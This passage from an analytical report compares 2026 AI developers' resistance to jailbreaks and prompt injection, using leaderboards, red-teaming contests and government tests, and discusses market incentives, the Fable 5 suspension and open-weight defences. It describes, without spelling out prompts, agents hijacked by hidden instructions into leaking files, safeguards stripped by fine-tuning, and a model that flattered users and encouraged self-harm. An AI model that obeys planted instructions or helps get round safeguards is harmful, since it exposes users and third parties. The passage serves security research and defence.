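In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison that named the developers. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand automated prompts to four models under identical conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

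FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It jailbroke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested for $58, and in cyber alone for $24.

The figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so its result doesn't show that the two strongest models were unbreakable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June. In February, UK AISI had announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may become a less useful measure.

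Google's result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that robustness favours large firms. Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked strong safeguards even though Google is far richer than Anthropic and 23 years older, has decades of experience with spam and forbidden uploads, and can learn about attacks from a huge user base.

Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the gap either. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. It concludes that "security today is a choice". The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, which Google can easily afford. A start-up could use the same published methods, but might struggle to pay for that investment.

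Google's newer models still seem to be behind. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In tests published in November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2 and 2.9 percent.

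Even these small percentages matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 12 attempts for a 50% chance of success against Neon and about 50 against Astra. The extra attempts protect people only if OpenAI notices them and bans the account.

### Public competitions

Competitions test models against people who invent new attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest that Gray Swan hosted. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. They attacked 13 leading models, which worked as coding agents, operated computers or used other tools.

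Participants broke every model at least once, but they broke some far more often than others. As in AISI's analysis, more capable models weren't consistently safer.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. Criminals can therefore reuse attacks developed against the leading companies on a company with weaker defences. But if that company could get records of successful attacks on the leaders, it could use them to test its own system and catch up, without waiting for criminals to try them first. The contest's organisers already share such data with CAISI.

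Gray Swan has since expanded these contests. Kahn (2026) reported in October that the new version offered $300,000 in prizes, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, so a company's fame doesn't affect how hard they try. That would help an unknown start-up, though the start-up still has to get its model into the contest.

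The November 2026 round covered 24 models. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate, and in 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst across Gray Swan's tests, and Nvidia's Nemotron models are open-weight.

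Another Nvidia model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, did well in a different test. F5, which sells security software, gave it 94.65 points in the August edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 98.01. A single result is therefore weak evidence about a developer, since the ranking can change with the model and the attacks.

Some patterns do hold across tests. F5 (2026) placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last when both joined its ranking in August, in line with FAR.AI's results. F5 and Gray Swan both profit when customers worry about AI security, but FAR.AI sells no AI security products and found a gap between developers at least as wide.

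F5's figures also suggest that a developer's practices affect security more than a model's abilities do. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.40 for security, almost as high as Fable 5, although its average performance was 23.7 percent, compared with Fable 5's 59.9 percent.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has compared American models with those of three younger Chinese developers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

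The evaluation had a political purpose. It responded to a presidential plan that required CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that American AI dominates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models, so it didn't test any extra safeguards in DeepSeek's own service.

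In May 2026, FAR.AI researchers attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. These attacks took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work.

The quickest attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it still worked unchanged. A test suite of known jailbreaks would have caught it, and even a small company can afford one, so DeepSeek's problem here was clearly not a lack of attack data.

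Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did better. It was founded in 2019 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked agents built on GLM-5.2, the company's open-weight model. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than other Chinese open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

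GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to help build working attacks on software in ten tests, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

In CAISI's results, a model's capability score is also a poor guide to its robustness. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4 percent on GPQA, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4, differences small enough to be due to chance.

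In August, Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company added safeguards against malicious requests and limited sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. Anthropic has a similar programme, so a much smaller company can adopt at least some of the leaders' practices.

There is less evidence about Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship in 2025, but published no jailbreak or hijacking results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the newer model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build software exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The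 American models in that assessment ran with some of their safeguards switched off, so comparing them with K3 shows differences in ability, not robustness.

### Eight developers compared

The table combines these results with each company's age and resources. The shares of business spending are Menlo Ventures' figures for 2026, given earlier. The tests used different attacks and scoring, so only results from the same test are directly comparable.

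| Developer | Founded | Resources | Safeguards against misuse | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1993 | Dominates AI chips | Easiest of 24 models to break in November contest (11.4% of attempts) | No figure |
| Google | 1998 | Very rich parent company; 9% of business spending on models | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 | No figure |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 31% of business spending | No universal jailbreak below $14,000 | Better than GLM-5.2 |
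| Z.ai | 2019 | $105 million revenue in 2025 | Refused most malicious cyber requests; weaker on biology | No success for 31 public attacks |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 55% of business spending | No universal jailbreak below $14,000 | Better than GLM-5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | Enormous stock of computing power | Grok 4.5 broke for $58 | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No figure | 98–100% of attacks succeeded | 12 times as likely to be hijacked as leading American models |
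| Moonshot AI | 2023 | No figure | Did not block exploit development; no jailbreak figure | No figure |

A company's age predicts very little about how robust its models are. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has some of the strongest results, while the two oldest companies have some of the weaker ones. But Anthropic's founders brought experience from OpenAI, so its age understates how long its people had worked on these problems.

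Developers' resources match the differences in robustness somewhat better. Of the five richest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic had strong safeguards against misuse and the other three had weak ones. None of the three smaller developers had consistently strong safeguards, though Z.ai did well on some measures. Wealth is clearly not enough to ensure strong safeguards, but it may be necessary.

Z.ai is the closest to a counterexample. The $50 million defence budget assumed earlier would have been almost half of its 2025 revenue, so Z.ai very likely spent much less. But investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, and it can raise money that an ordinary start-up can't.

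### Other explanations for the gaps

The three smaller developers are all Chinese and all release open-weight models, so the table can't separate the effects of size, country and release policy. CAISI also tested the American models with their safeguards switched on, but the Chinese models without the additional safeguards that a hosting company might provide. A fairer test of size would include a small company that keeps its model closed and runs its own classifiers.

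Priorities may matter more than any of these. SpaceXAI has enough computing power to run good classifiers, but FAR.AI estimates that $58 is enough to break its model. If that is because the company chose to work on other things, it could catch up quickly once it decided to make robustness a priority. Companies with more dangerous models also have more reason to defend them, as Anthropic had with Fable 5.

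Most of the misuse tests cover biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, where the leading developers have concentrated their defences. A ranking based on fraud or harassment might look different. Most of the tests also don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that does include this measure.

Government testing can create part of the gap. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that findings from its AI Security Institute (AISI) help companies strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Companies that cooperate therefore get expert red-teaming from the government. Because AISI mostly studies the most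 advanced models, this gives leading developers an advantage, though governments could extend the same help to smaller firms.

Because AISI's results are anonymous, readers can't check this effect by seeing whether the companies AISI had worked with longest had the strongest safeguards. AISI also has no legal power to demand access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. If this continues, AISI will know less about the developers with the best measured safeguards, and outsiders such as FAR.AI will be able to test their models only after release.

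## Whether buyers reward robustness, and what size costs

Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest measured safeguards in 2026, but robustness helps a company grow only if customers or regulators reward it. The fourth premise is that they do, and the fifth is that size brings no equally large disadvantage. In June 2026 the US government's response to one reported jailbreak took Anthropic's best models off the market, which counts against both premises.

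### Who suffers when a safeguard fails

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to read its email, and a hidden instruction makes the agent send a client's file to a stranger. The firm may lose the client and face a lawsuit. This is a private harm, meaning it falls on the buyer. If the firm expects such attacks to cost it $100,000 a year, protection that stops nine in ten of them is worth up to $90,000 a year.

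If a criminal uses the same model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Economists call this an external harm because it falls on neither the seller nor the buyer. The law firm gains almost nothing from safeguards against it, but loses time when they interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly interrupts four of each programmer's 100 weekly sessions with the model, for ten minutes each. At $100 an hour, that costs the firm about $3,200 per programmer in a 48-week year.

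The provider also loses money when it bans customers who break its rules, because they stop paying for its models and no other customer pays more as a result.

Some misuse also harms buyers. A jailbreak can embarrass a business with a public chatbot. In December 2023, for example, a visitor got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Monitoring for misuse can also protect customers whose login details criminals have stolen. So buyers have some reason to pay for misuse defences, though much less than outside victims do.

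### What buyers cannot see

Buyers who want protection still have to recognise it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

Suppose a business expects to lose $120 per user a year to prompt injection with a weak AI assistant, and $20 with a robust one. It would pay $100 more for a robust assistant if it could tell which assistants were robust. If it can't, and thinks half of those on sale are robust, it will pay a premium of only $50 for any of them. A developer gets that $50 whether or not its assistant is robust, so it loses money by spending $60 per user on robustness. As developers cut back, buyers learn to expect less robustness and the premium shrinks further. Eventually nobody may sell a robust assistant, even though robustness would save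 buyers $40 more per user than it costs to provide.

Buyers don't learn much from experience either. They may not notice a successful attack, and a year without known incidents could mean that defences were good or that nobody attacked. Buyers may therefore rely on a company's reputation, which favours established developers whether or not their systems are better. Independent tests would help a little-known company with good defences. But most public tests measure misuse, which buyers have the least reason to pay to prevent, and four of the eight developers compared earlier have no figure for prompt injection.

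### What customers have paid for

Menlo Ventures' figures are weak evidence that buyers reward robustness. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards did best in FAR.AI's comparison, gained business, while Google, whose safeguards did worse, lost more than half of its share. But few buyers could have relied on that ranking, because FAR.AI didn't publish it until July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also had very capable models, which could also explain their gains. SpaceXAI was gaining business customers quickly in October, although its model had done worst in the comparison.

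Prices are no easier to interpret. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Customers were evidently paying for its abilities, since its safeguards were set to block harmless requests more often than those of any earlier Claude model.

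Those safeguards did earn money indirectly, because without them Anthropic would presumably have kept Fable 5 off general sale. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Being able to sell a powerful model at all may be the largest commercial reward for preventing misuse, but it matters only to a developer that would otherwise withhold a dangerous model.

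Customers have objected most to things they can see. Two days after Fable 5 launched, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over its silent downgrades, and Anthropic changed course. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advises businesses on the 30-day data retention rule, which any customer can read in the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists that rule, unpopular Opus models and a strong new model from OpenAI among the likely reasons Anthropic's revenue grew only 45 percent between the second and third quarters.

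Workers may reward a safety reputation more than customers do. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it was trying to recruit.

Insurers could also reward robustness by charging less to cover safer systems. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Other insurers want to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims that arise from generative AI. A business with such an exclusion bears the whole loss itself, which gives it more reason to choose a robust chatbot even though it gets no discount for doing so.

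### A model in which safety slows the leader

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that pressure to be safe can help newcomers, because large companies face more of it. Its model covers safety in general, including resistance to jailbreaks.

Two companies each train a system to answer queries. A query is a list of numbers *x*. The most useful answer is ⟨β₁, *x*⟩ and the safest is ⟨β₂, *x*⟩, where β₁ and β₂ are lists of weights and the brackets mean multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. A company collects *N* queries and labels a share α with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest. It then fits its own weights, β, by ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Its performance loss is the average of (⟨β₁, *x*⟩ − ⟨β, *x*⟩)², and its safety loss is the same average with β₂ in place of β₁.

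Each company tries to perform as well as it can while keeping its safety loss below a threshold τ, above which its reputation suffers. The incumbent has the stricter threshold. Customers choose whichever system performs better, so the entrant needs enough data to match the incumbent's performance.

With unlimited data, the incumbent's weights settle at αβ₁ + (1 − α)β₂. If *L* is the average squared difference between the most useful and the safest answers, the incumbent's safety loss is α²*L* and its performance loss is (1 − α)²*L*. The best it can do is set α to √(τ/*L*), which leaves a performance loss of

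*G* = (√*L* − √τ)²

that more data can't remove. An entrant with no safety threshold labels every query with the most useful answer, and its loss shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−ν), where ν measures how quickly it learns from data. It catches up when *N* reaches roughly *G*^(−1/ν). So an entrant with a finite amount of data can match an incumbent with an unlimited amount.

For example, let *L* be 1 and τ be 0.64. The incumbent then labels 80 percent of its queries for usefulness and can't get its loss below 0.04. If ν is 0.34, a value Jagadeesan and colleagues take from research on language models, the entrant needs about 13,000 examples, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify. If the incumbent's threshold τ were looser, at 0.81, the entrant would need about 760,000.

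When the incumbent's data is limited, the number of examples the entrant needs grows as a power of the incumbent's number. The exponent falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0 as the incumbent's data increases. The table continues the example with τ = 0.64, assuming that β₁ and β₂ are uncorrelated.

| Incumbent's examples | Exponent | Entrant's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 3,200 |
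| 100,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 13,000 |

An incumbent with little data makes mistakes mainly because it has too few examples, so the entrant needs as many examples as the incumbent. With more data, the incumbent must penalise large weights more heavily to avoid overfitting to the safety labels, and it learns less from each new example. Eventually the compromise with safety accounts for most of its loss, and more data hardly helps.

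The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it has to meet a standard of its own. Let *D* be the gap between the lowest performance losses the two companies could reach with unlimited data. If the incumbent has unlimited data, the data the entrant needs scales as *D*^(−2.94) when the gap is wide and as *D*^(−3.94) when it is narrower, so halving the gap multiplies the amount by about 8 or 15, respectively. If both companies face the same standard, the entrant never quite catches up.

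### Whether the model's assumptions hold

In their theory, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that safety reduces performance. They point to language models that became less useful after training to follow users' intentions, for instance because they hedged too much. Fable 5's false positives similarly make it less useful. But the loss can be small, as it was with Anthropic's later classifiers against weapons misuse. Anthropic can also adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, whereas in the theory the safety labels change the same weights that produce useful answers.

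The assumption mostly fails for prompt injection. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions isn't doing its job, so the safest answer is usually also the most useful one. In the model, the more closely safety and usefulness align, the more data the entrant needs. The result therefore applies mainly to misuse, where safeguards hinder some customers.

The other main assumption is that entrants face less scrutiny. Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons: some regulation is stricter for models trained with a lot of computing power, and a large company's many users are more likely to discover its failures. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic raises a related worry in its prospectus, that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster.

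But small companies don't always escape scrutiny. The US government published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek two years after the company was founded, and app stores removed Parler while it was still small. A bank may also demand more evidence of safety from an unknown supplier than from a famous one. The model, by contrast, assumes that customers care only about performance, so an entrant loses no sales by neglecting safety.

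Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't study whether the entrant survives in the long run, and that entrants' lower standards could start a race to the bottom. In slides about the paper, they list a comparison with the behaviour of real language models as future work. The general idea is plausible for misuse, but the exponents describe a simplified market that nobody has yet checked against a real one.

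### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described Fable 5 as an attempt to offer customers the most advanced AI without the catastrophic misuse that Anthropic had feared from earlier Mythos models.

Researchers at Amazon soon found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House, possibly after telling Anthropic. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also competes with the company and sells rival models. The researchers may have been sincerely alarmed, though one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. A leading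 developer can expect well-funded rivals to look for flaws in its models, but they probably won't look for them in a start-up's.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

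The two sides disagreed about who was at fault. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak, and Semafor reported that the company had dismissed the White House's concerns. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit.

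Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that the usual response to a jailbreak is to report it to the company and let the company fix it. By Monday, more than 100 security experts were demanding a reversal, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026).

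The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal, with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique but produced more false positives. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

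So a regulator penalised the developer whose safeguards did best or nearly best in later public tests. If other companies expect the same treatment, they may make their safeguards stricter than customers want, or delay releasing their models. An analyst suggested to Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release.

### Would a smaller company have survived?

A smaller company with a weaker model would probably have escaped the order. Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same exploit, but the order covered only Anthropic's two new models. Company size alone can't explain this, because OpenAI is also large. Officials had better reason to worry about Fable 5's other abilities than about the exploit, and an equally capable model from a start-up would probably have worried them just as much.

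Politics may also have played a part. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". A start-up without political opponents in Washington might have been given a phone call and a week to fix the flaw, but it would also have had fewer allies and fewer senior engineers to send there to argue its case.

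Anthropic could easily afford the interruption. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. At that second-quarter rate, losing all its revenue for 19 days would have cost about $2.4 billion, less than 2 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand by the time of its October filing. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because customers could still use its older models. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the company sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its valuation in June was nearly $1 trillion.

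Suppose a start-up has one model, $10 million in cash, revenue of $1 million a month and costs of $2.5 million a month. Its cash would last almost seven months. A 19-day suspension would cost it about $630,000 in revenue, and it would run out of cash less than two weeks sooner. If half of its customers never returned, its cash would last a little under five months from the start of the suspension.

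The start-up could survive that, but nobody knew in June how long the suspension would last. On 18 June, FutureSearch's 80 percent range for Fable 5's return ran from late June 2026 to the end of January 2027. With no revenue, the start-up would run out of money in October. Investors would hesitate to give it more while the government kept its only product off the market.

### Popular systems as targets

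Criminals may also prefer to attack popular systems. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in web pages that AI assistants visit a million times in total. An assistant with 55 percent of the market makes 550,000 of those visits, and one with 1 percent makes 10,000. If the attack works on 0.2 percent of visits by the large assistant and 10 percent of visits by the small one, it succeeds 1,100 times against the large assistant and 1,000 times against the small one. An attacker who has to choose between them would find them almost equally attractive, although the large one is 50 times as robust.

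A small provider's obscurity protects it only when each new attack takes a lot of work. FAR.AI needed $58 to jailbreak Grok 4.5, and at that price an attacker can afford to target small providers too. Attacks on leading models also often work unchanged on weaker ones. And a provider loses the protection of obscurity as it grows.

People who want help with a crime mostly care about what a model can do and how easily they can get it to comply, so they have little reason to choose a model because it is popular. The evidence from email and payments is mixed on this point. Size is probably a disadvantage for AI companies, especially for prompt injection, but not large enough to cancel the benefits of a much better defence.

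### One flaw, many customers

Reliance on one supplier can be dangerous even if that supplier is unusually secure. Dan Geer and six colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), when Microsoft's Windows ran on over 90% of personal computers. They argued that attackers could use a single flaw to disable most of the world's computers at once. A trade group that represented several of Microsoft's rivals published the paper, and Geer soon lost his job at a security company that worked for Microsoft.

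An attack on one dominant supplier can do more harm than separate attacks on smaller suppliers that affect the same total number of users, because harm can grow faster than the number of victims. For example, if every hospital in a city loses its computers, none of them can take the others' patients. Suppose total harm is proportional to the square of the share of users affected, with 1 representing a disaster that affects everyone, and each supplier has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. With one supplier, the expected harm is 0.1. With four equal suppliers whose flaws are independent, it is 0.0325, about a third as much.

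But if the single supplier could cut its chance of such a flaw to 3.25 percent, the expected harm would be the same as with four suppliers. A big enough scale advantage in defence can therefore offset the danger of relying on one company.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that fears about uniform software were too simple. They favoured using the same software widely but automatically varying its copies, so that an attack on one copy often fails on another. AI companies can also fix a hosted model for all its users at once. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every user as soon as Fable 5 returned, whereas in 2003 many Windows users were slow to install security updates.

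Buying from several AI companies may add less diversity than it seems to, since many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models. Small deployers that all buy the same outside defence also share its flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though there was no attack.

The suspension of Fable 5 was another failure that affected every customer at once. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, describes European and Canadian leaders' alarm that American rules could suddenly cut off their projects. The US Department of War, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic, announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on one provider. Customers that insist on a second supplier limit how much of the market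 the leader can take, though they are more likely to choose another large developer than a start-up.

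## What open-weight releases change

A customer who doesn't want to depend on one AI company can run an open-weight model instead, but the customer then has to defend it. The provider of a closed model sees attacks on it, bans the attackers and retrains its classifiers. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for the copies that other people run.

### After the download

When a criminal downloads a model and runs it on a rented server, the prompts never reach the developer, so the developer collects no abuse telemetry and has no account to ban. If someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the criminal has no reason to install it, and some honest users won't bother to.

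*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Users can also remove the safeguards. A separate safety classifier runs only if the user's software calls it. The effects of refusal training are in the weights, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can undo them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately disabled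 the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models.

A developer can keep learning from attacks for a while if it releases the weights last. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered it through its own service, and published the weights last. Many customers keep using a developer's own service after the weights are out, so the developer still sees some attacks. To learn about the attacks it can't see, Tse and colleagues suggest watching how people abuse similar closed models. That would make open-weight developers partly dependent on what their closed rivals choose to publish.

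### Who can see and fix what

Four kinds of party can defend an open-weight model, and each sees a different part of the problem. One is a host, which runs the model on its own computers and serves it to many customers.

| Party | Attacks it faces | What it can observe | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tampering with the weights, jailbreaks on its own service | Its own service, altered copies that people publish, researchers' reports | Its next model and its own service |
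| Host | Jailbreaks, stolen customer accounts | Prompts and answers, unless contracts forbid it | Filters, bans, and the version it serves |
| Firm running the model privately | Prompt injection, misuse by its staff or users | Everything on its own system | Permissions, filters, and its choice of model |
| Individual | Prompt injection, altered copies with hidden flaws | Their own use only | Permissions and the version they install |

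A hospital might use a private copy of an open-weight model to summarise referral letters. If the model followed hidden instructions in a letter to send patient records elsewhere, the hospital and its patients would suffer, so the hospital has a strong incentive to prevent this. It can keep complete logs, stop the model from sending email, and install a classifier. But it sees only the attacks on itself, and may go for years without seeing one.

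The individual in the last row may also be the attacker. When someone uses a model with its safeguards removed to write fraud letters at home, no defender is monitoring that use.

### Safety classifiers anyone can download

The hospital doesn't have to train its own classifier, because several large companies give theirs away. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known series. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which, like Zentropi's classifier, applies whatever written policy the user gives it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk. Most small firms are in that position. According to TechInformed, the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

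Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3 percent on OpenAI's internal test and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent. Both scores are low partly because the test counts an answer as correct only if it is right under several policies at once. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, reports that the smaller version averaged 81.8 out of 100 on seven easier test sets. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on a lot of labelled data can still do better on some complex risks, and that its model may be too slow or expensive to check everything.

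*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ran 35 downloadable classifiers through the same tests, and the table shows six of them. The second and third columns of results come from Russian requests with disguised wording, such as swapped letters. Each harmful request in that set has a harmless counterpart on the same subject.

| Classifier | Parameters | English prompt injections caught | Disguised harmful requests missed | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Median delay |
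|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 90% | 21% | 3% | 72 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 88% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 83% | 16% | 11% | 55 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 71% | 38% | 8% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66% | 16% | 24% | 86 ms |

The team built HiveTraceGuard-Pro and used the Russian tests while developing it, so its results probably overstate how well it works. The differences among the others are more trustworthy. Llama Guard 4 is the largest of the six and caught the fewest prompt injections, so a small firm doesn't need expensive hardware to run one of the better classifiers. The false positive rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where few harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

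Large platforms can share some of what they have learned by releasing classifiers. In *RealGuard* (2026), a classifier released by the games platform Roblox caught 86 percent of harmful answers, while Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent.

Classifiers can do much worse on new attacks than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91 percent on the published prompts to 34 percent on the new ones. The new prompts may have been unusually difficult, but the accuracy of Granite Guardian 3.2, a smaller classifier from IBM, fell by only 6.3 points, so Qwen3Guard had probably overfitted to the published prompts. A firm that chooses a classifier by its benchmark score could therefore get far less protection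 than it expects, and it may not find out unless it has many attacks of its own to test with.

Attackers can download these classifiers too. If a classifier misses 17 percent of prompt injections, an attacker who tests six different injections on their own copy can expect about one to get past it, and sends only that one. The firm using the classifier never sees the failed attempts that might have warned it. A closed provider's classifier is harder to practise on, because the provider sees every attempt and can ban the account. A small firm can regain some of this protection by fine-tuning the classifier on private examples, or by paying a security company that keeps its own classifier updated.

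Downloadable classifiers mainly protect the deployer. They also protect third parties from people who use a model through someone else's service and can't switch the classifier off, but not from anyone who runs the model themselves.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

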